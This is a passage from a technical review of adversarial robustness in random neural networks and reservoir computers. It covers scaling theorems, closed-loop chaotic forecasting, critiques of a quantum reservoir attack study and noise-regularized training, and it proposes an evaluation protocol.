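Each $a_i$ is 1 or −1 at random, the entries of each $w_i$ are Gaussian with variance $1/d$, and $\psi$ is the activation function. The sign of $f$ is the predicted class. They proved that a single step along the gradient, only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ as long as the input, flips the sign with high probability. The theorem covers smooth activation functions such as tanh if the width grows more slowly than exponentially with $d$, and ReLU over a narrower range of widths.

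The intuition comes from a linear model with 10,000 inputs of size 1 and random weights of size 0.01. The terms mostly cancel, so the output is typically around 1. Shifting every input by 0.01 against the sign of its weight changes the output by $10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 1$, enough to bring a typical output to zero. With 100 inputs and weights of size 0.1, the same effect needs a shift of 0.1. The random network behaves like the linear model because its gradient hardly changes over such a short step. The result supports the explanation of adversarial examples that Goodfellow and colleagues gave in 2014.

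For ReLU networks, Bubeck and colleagues note that one fixed direction, $a_1 w_1 + \dots + a_k w_k$, can replace the gradient at every input. An attacker could compute this direction in advance.

Later work removed most of the restrictions. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the theorem to any fixed number of layers. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed the upper limit on width and allowed a broad class of activation functions. Its proof requires the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, not in every direction around the input.

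De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*, proved that for very wide random networks, no perturbation much smaller than $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the input's size is likely to change the class, up to logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the input dimension. Their simulations agreed with this scaling for $d$ of about 100 and above. A perturbation in a direction chosen independently of the network usually has to reach a fixed fraction of the input's size before the class changes. Adversarial perturbations can therefore be smaller than random ones by a factor that grows roughly as $\sqrt{d}$.

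### Why the theorems do not cover reservoirs

The multi-layer theorems assume that each layer has its own independent random weights, but a reservoir applies the same $W$ at every step. Depth is another obstacle to applying them, because a reservoir that reads 1,000 steps unrolls into 1,000 layers, and the constants in the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues worsen rapidly with depth. Bartlett and colleagues also prove that some very deep random networks are almost constant functions, which leaves an attacker nothing to exploit. Unlike those networks, a reservoir receives new input at every layer, so its latest input passes through only one layer.

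The readout is also trained, whereas the theorems assume output weights that are random and independent of the hidden ones. Ridge regression fits the output weights to the reservoir's states. It may produce small weights spread over many nodes, or large weights that nearly cancel, which would make the reservoir more fragile than a random network. De Palma and colleagues found that training hardly changed the distance to the nearest wrong answer on handwritten digits and reduced it about threefold on CIFAR-10. This suggests that training does not necessarily remove the weakness, but those networks were feed-forward and training changed all their weights.

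Many reservoirs also have too few inputs for the scaling to be a serious concern. If the same scaling held for a reservoir that effectively remembers 20 steps, a harmful perturbation would be about 22% of the input's size with one variable per step, 13% with the three variables of the Lorenz system, and 3% with 64 variables. These figures ignore unknown constants and the usually greater influence of recent inputs, but they suggest that reservoirs that forecast large spatial systems are more vulnerable than the small demonstrations common in the field.

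The conditions that Deka and colleagues derived for recurrent networks don't apply to reservoir computers with the echo state property. One of them requires the difference between two runs to grow even when both receive the same input, which contradicts that property.

### Closed-loop forecasts of chaos

In a closed loop, a perturbation doesn't have to fade. Once the reservoir runs on its own predictions, the Jacobian of one step becomes

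$$(1-\alpha) I + \alpha D_s (W + W_{in} W_{out})$$

If the reservoir has learned a chaotic system well, these Jacobians stretch small errors at about the same rate as the system does. A model that forecasts such a system accurately therefore has to be sensitive to its starting state.

For an error that starts at $e_0$ and grows at the Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$, the time until it reaches size 1 is $\ln(1/e_0)/\lambda$. The Lorenz system's largest exponent is about 0.906 per unit of time, which gives:

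| Error when the loop closes | Time until the error reaches 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 10.2 |
| 0.001 | 7.6 |
| 0.01 | 5.1 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 |

If an attacker's perturbation causes an error of 0.01, when random noise of the same size would cause 0.001, the forecast becomes about 2.5 time units shorter, or a third. In the earlier example with one linear unit and 50 inputs, the attacker's perturbation had four to seven times the effect of noise, which would shorten the forecast by 1.5 to 2.1 time units. The defender's gain is also logarithmic, so a tenfold reduction in the attacker's budget extends the forecast by only 2.5 units.

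The calculation uses an average growth rate, but errors grow faster in some parts of the Lorenz attractor than in others, so an attacker who can choose when to act may do better. The trained loop may also have unstable directions that the real system lacks, as Oishi and colleagues found. Pushing the state in one of those directions could drive the forecast away from the attractor. An error along the attractor is less serious in one respect, because the forecast has the wrong timing but still looks like the Lorenz system.

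### Gradient attacks on a simulated quantum reservoir

The 2025 experiment by Tariq and colleagues attacked a reservoir of Rydberg atoms, which lasers excite to a high energy level at which neighbouring atoms interact strongly. They simulated the atoms on graphics processors. Their standard reservoir has 8 atoms, and it processes an image as follows:

1. Shrink the image and cut it into patches.
2. Reduce each patch to one number per atom by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the patches vary most.
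3. Rescale the numbers and use them to set the laser frequency at each atom.
4. Let the atoms interact for 3 microseconds and record, at six moments, the average state of each atom and the correlation of each pair. With 8 atoms this gives $6 \times (8 + 28) = 216$ numbers.
5. Average these over the patches and pass them to a small neural network, the only part that learns.

The three datasets contained images of handwritten digits, clothing and Japanese characters. Each had 1,000 images in ten classes, 700 for training and 300 for testing. The attacks were FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, which searches for the smallest $L_2$ change that moves an image across the boundary between two classes. All three attacks had budgets up to 0.1. Tariq and colleagues report that the network with the reservoir was more accurate than the network alone at every budget, and that the advantage grew with the number of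 atoms.

The paper describes the attacks as white-box but doesn't explain how gradients pass through the resizing, the rescaling and the simulated atoms, so it is unclear whether they passed through the reservoir. If the attacks skipped any of these stages, gradient masking could account for much of the apparent robustness. Nothing fundamental prevented computing the full gradients, because 256 complex numbers describe the state of eight atoms and an ordinary computer can differentiate the simulation.

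The attacks also look weak. PGD took 100 steps of 0.001, so starting from the clean image, it could reach the largest budget only by changing a pixel in the same direction at every step. The paper itself describes about 40 steps of 0.008 as close to the worst case. DeepFool's limit of 0.1 applied to the $L_2$ norm. FGSM with a budget of 0.1 per pixel changes a full 784-pixel image by 2.8 in $L_2$ norm, which is 28 times as much.

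Part of the gain is higher clean accuracy. The main score averages the difference in accuracy between the two models over all budgets. Suppose one model falls from 90% to 60% under attack and the other from 80% to 50%. The first would have a 10-point advantage, although both lost 30 points. Tariq and colleagues acknowledge that the reservoir also improved clean accuracy, but their score doesn't separate this from robustness. Comparing the drops, or attacking only images that both models classify correctly, would separate them. With 300 test images, an accuracy of 80% also has a margin of error of about 4.5 points.

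The effect of reservoir size is just as hard to isolate. In the main comparison, Tariq and colleagues used 4 atoms for 4 classes, 6 for 6, and so on up to 10. Adding atoms therefore came with a harder task, more components from each patch, and more inputs to the readout, which rose from 60 to 330. Comparing the reservoir with a fixed, random, non-quantum transformation that has the same preprocessing and number of outputs would show whether the atoms matter.

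Even a clean result would be weak evidence about time series. Every patch starts from the same atomic state and the laser settings stay constant while the atoms interact, so the reservoir never carries information from one input to the next. Tariq and colleagues leave time series to future work. An attack on a quantum forecaster should be possible, because Ahmed, Tennie and Magri (2025) derived the necessary Jacobian in *Robust quantum reservoir computers for forecasting chaotic dynamics*. They found that simulated noise in the quantum system improved robustness, but they did not study attacks.

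### Training reservoirs with noise

The defence closest to existing practice is to add noise to the training inputs. Wikner, Harvey and colleagues (2022), in *Stabilizing Machine Learning Prediction of Dynamics*, did this to keep closed-loop forecasts from drifting into unrealistic behaviour. They also replaced the random noise with a penalty that has nearly the same effect:

$$\frac{\beta}{T} \sum_t \sum_{k=0}^{3} \left\| \frac{\partial y_t}{\partial x_{t-k}} \right\|_F^2$$

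Here $y_t$ is the one-step forecast, $T$ is the number of training steps, and the norm sums the squares of all entries. The penalized gradient is the same input gradient an attacker would use, limited to the last four inputs. Training most recurrent networks with such a penalty requires second derivatives, but in a reservoir the penalty is quadratic in $W_{out}$, so the readout still has an exact solution.

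The tests used 500-node reservoirs on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard model of chaos in space and time, sampled at 64 points. The table shows how many long forecasts stayed realistic and the median time before the error passed 20% of the typical distance between two states. One Lyapunov time is the time a small error takes to grow by a factor of $e$.

| Training | Realistic forecasts, of 1,000 | Accurate for (Lyapunov times) |
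|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 | 0.05 |
| Ridge | 565 | 0.71 |
| Ridge and gradient penalty, latest input only | 1,000 | 2.88 |
| Ridge and noise | 1,000 | 4.24 |
| Ridge and gradient penalty, last four inputs | 1,000 | 4.27 |

Lower sensitivity to the input thus improved the forecasts, at least at the regularization strengths that Wikner and colleagues chose for stability and accuracy. The best noise level had a standard deviation about 0.0002 times that of the data. Attacks on classifiers commonly allow perturbations of 0.1 standard deviations, which is 500 times as large. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a penalty strong enough to resist such an attack would still allow accurate forecasts.

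Noise tolerance is also different from adversarial robustness. For example, suppose two linear forecasters each have 256 inputs (64 points over four steps). The first has a weight of 1 on one input and zero on the rest, and the second has a weight of 1/16 on every input. Independent noise with standard deviation $\varepsilon$ moves both forecasts by a typical amount of $\varepsilon$, so they would score the same on a noise test. But an attacker who can change each input by $\varepsilon$ can move the first forecast by $\varepsilon$ and the second by $16\varepsilon$. In a closed loop, a starting error sixteen times as large would shorten a forecast by about 2.8 Lyapunov times.

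Noise training should still help against attacks, because halving the $L_2$ norm of a single output's gradient also halves the first-order damage from an $L_2$ attack. Wikner and colleagues ran no attacks, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

### Corrupted images

Fixed random weights don't even guarantee unusual tolerance of ordinary corruption. *RECAP* tested models trained on clean handwritten digits with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity. Its main score is the rise in error caused by the corruption, relative to the rise for AlexNet, an older image network:

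| Model | Clean error | Relative rise in error | Same, Gaussian noise only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 1.9% | 52.1% | 41% |
| Reservoir with ridge readout | 6.3% | 55.0% | 44% |
| Same reservoir, RECAP readout | 11.7% | 34.1% | 10% |

The reservoir with the usual readout had more than three times the ordinary network's error on clean inputs. Its relative rise in error under corruption was slightly larger on average, though smaller for a few corruptions, such as fog. The new readout sorts each node's average activity into eight levels, records which pairs of nodes share a level, and compares the pattern with a stored template for each class. With this readout, the error rose less but started much higher, and the score measures only the rise.

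The paper leaves adversarial robustness to future work. The sorting step in the new readout has a zero gradient almost everywhere, so a fair attack would have to replace that step with a smooth approximation or search without gradients.

### A sound test

A sound test would start with an ordinary echo state network in software, where full gradients are available. Researchers would differentiate through every step from the readout to the raw input, including any rescaling, and check a few entries of the gradient by slightly changing one input at a time and rerunning the network. They would then run PGD from several starting points, a gradient-free attack, and random noise of the same size. They would set the perturbation limit in standard deviations of the series and raise it until the attack clearly succeeds.

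The comparison needs an LSTM trained on the same series to about the same clean error. A third model, with the same tanh architecture and random starting weights as the reservoir but with every weight trained, would help explain any difference. If this model and the reservoir differ in robustness, the cause is the training, not the architecture.

Researchers should fit each reservoir with several ridge penalties, with and without the penalty on input gradients. If large readout weights that cancel each other cause most of the fragility, a moderately stronger ridge penalty should reduce the damage considerably while barely raising the clean error. If the damage falls only as the forecasts get worse, the task probably requires that sensitivity. Wikner and colleagues found that ridge regression alone kept only 565 of 1,000 forecasts realistic, which suggests testing many random reservoirs instead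 of one.

For forecasts, the test should cover both one-step predictions and closed loops. In a closed loop, researchers would perturb only the readings the model receives before it starts running on its own predictions, then measure how much sooner the forecast fails than it does with random noise. On the Lorenz system, they could compare that difference with the 2.5 time units expected from a perturbation aimed ten times better than the noise.

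Attacking 20 reservoirs of 500 nodes at each of five penalties, using 100 test series of 100 steps and 40 PGD steps per series, would require 400,000 gradients of about 50 million multiplications each. At a billion multiplications per second, an ordinary computer would finish in less than six hours.
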